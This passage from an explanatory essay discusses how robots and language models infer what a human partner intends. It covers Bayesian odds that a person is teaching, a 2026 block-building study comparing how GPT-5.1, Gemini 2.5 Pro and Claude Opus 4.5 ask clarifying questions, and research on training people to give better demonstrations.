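The result with the coloured tiles was the opposite, and differences between the two set-ups could explain why. People placed symbols only to inform the synthesiser, so nearly everyone was teaching. They could also see each guess and adapt to it. However, the comparison favoured the pragmatic version, because the literal one had no preference among programs that fitted. Other synthesisers prefer simpler programs, and one of those might have performed closer to the pragmatic version.

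### Working out who is teaching

A robot that meets the same person many times could try to learn whether she is teaching. In the grass example, suppose the robot finds out after each walk that the grass was fine. A teacher would always have taken the grass and an oblivious person would have taken it half the time, so each walk on the grass doubles the odds that she is teaching. After three such walks, even odds become 8 to 1. If teachers never make mistakes, one walk on the pavement would rule out teaching. But the robot needs some other way of learning her goal before it can judge how she signals it. In the coloured-tile experiment, for instance, a simulated observer could not identify every teacher from a single path.

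*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this problem in which the learner does find out, after each attempt, what its partner meant. A language model builds block structures from written instructions, some of which leave out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, leaves out only what the builder can work out from context. The other, Lisa, sometimes leaves things out when the obvious guess is wrong. The task uses instructions instead of demonstrations, but the model must similarly decide how much to read into what its partner does.

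Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. With Lisa, the obvious guess was right for only four of the 12. On a four-point scale, the models rated their confidence on incomplete instructions lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and asking a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5, so guessing was better only if the guess was more than 75% likely to be right. A builder who had worked out how each speaker gives instructions would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

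| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the three models changed its questions much to suit the speaker. Gemini lost almost 60 points by asking Pia about things it could have guessed, and GPT-5.1 guessed with Lisa when it should have asked. So a model can detect that a partner's omissions are unreliable and still not act on it. People who asked at least one question queried 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, although nobody answered questions in their version of the task. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

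A learner can also get better at recognising goals without judging whether the teacher is teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack three blocks in 35 possible arrangements. While practising, the learner earned extra reward whenever it could tell from its own movements which arrangement it had been aiming for. They call this learner pragmatic but distinguish its skill from detecting whether the teacher is teaching.

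They trained some teachers in the same way, so that their demonstrations were less ambiguous. Suppose the goal is to put the blue and green blocks together, and the green block is already next to a red one. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear, whereas moving the blue block over would leave it near both of the others. Pairing such a teacher with such a learner led to faster learning than ordinary demonstrations did, especially when demonstrations were few. The teacher and learner were both programs, and after each demonstration the teacher told the learner whether it had inferred the right goal, which a person might not have the patience to do.

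### Helping people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human instead of the robot. Their ranking supports this, because either robot does at least as well with a teaching human as with an oblivious one. They also suggest that a simpler robot might be better overall if people find it easier to teach.

Training is one way to do this. Sun and colleagues gave novices guidance that greatly improved what a robot learned from them. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports similar results. Teaching quality rose by 79% on the skills people had practised and by 64% on others, and the improvement lasted. In the same study, people without guidance began with large movements pointing at the target, and most then varied the direction of their movements but not the size. A pragmatic robot that expected well-chosen demonstrations from these people would have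 read too much into the size of each movement.

As people teach a robot, it can also show them what it has understood. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a person shows a robot how to tidy up. Each time she picks up an object, the robot looks towards where it thinks the object belongs. If it looks at the wrong shelf, she knows what to demonstrate next, and once it consistently looks at the right shelves, she can stop. This could help with either of the errors in the grass example, because the teacher would see the robot's mistaken conclusion before the robot acted on it.
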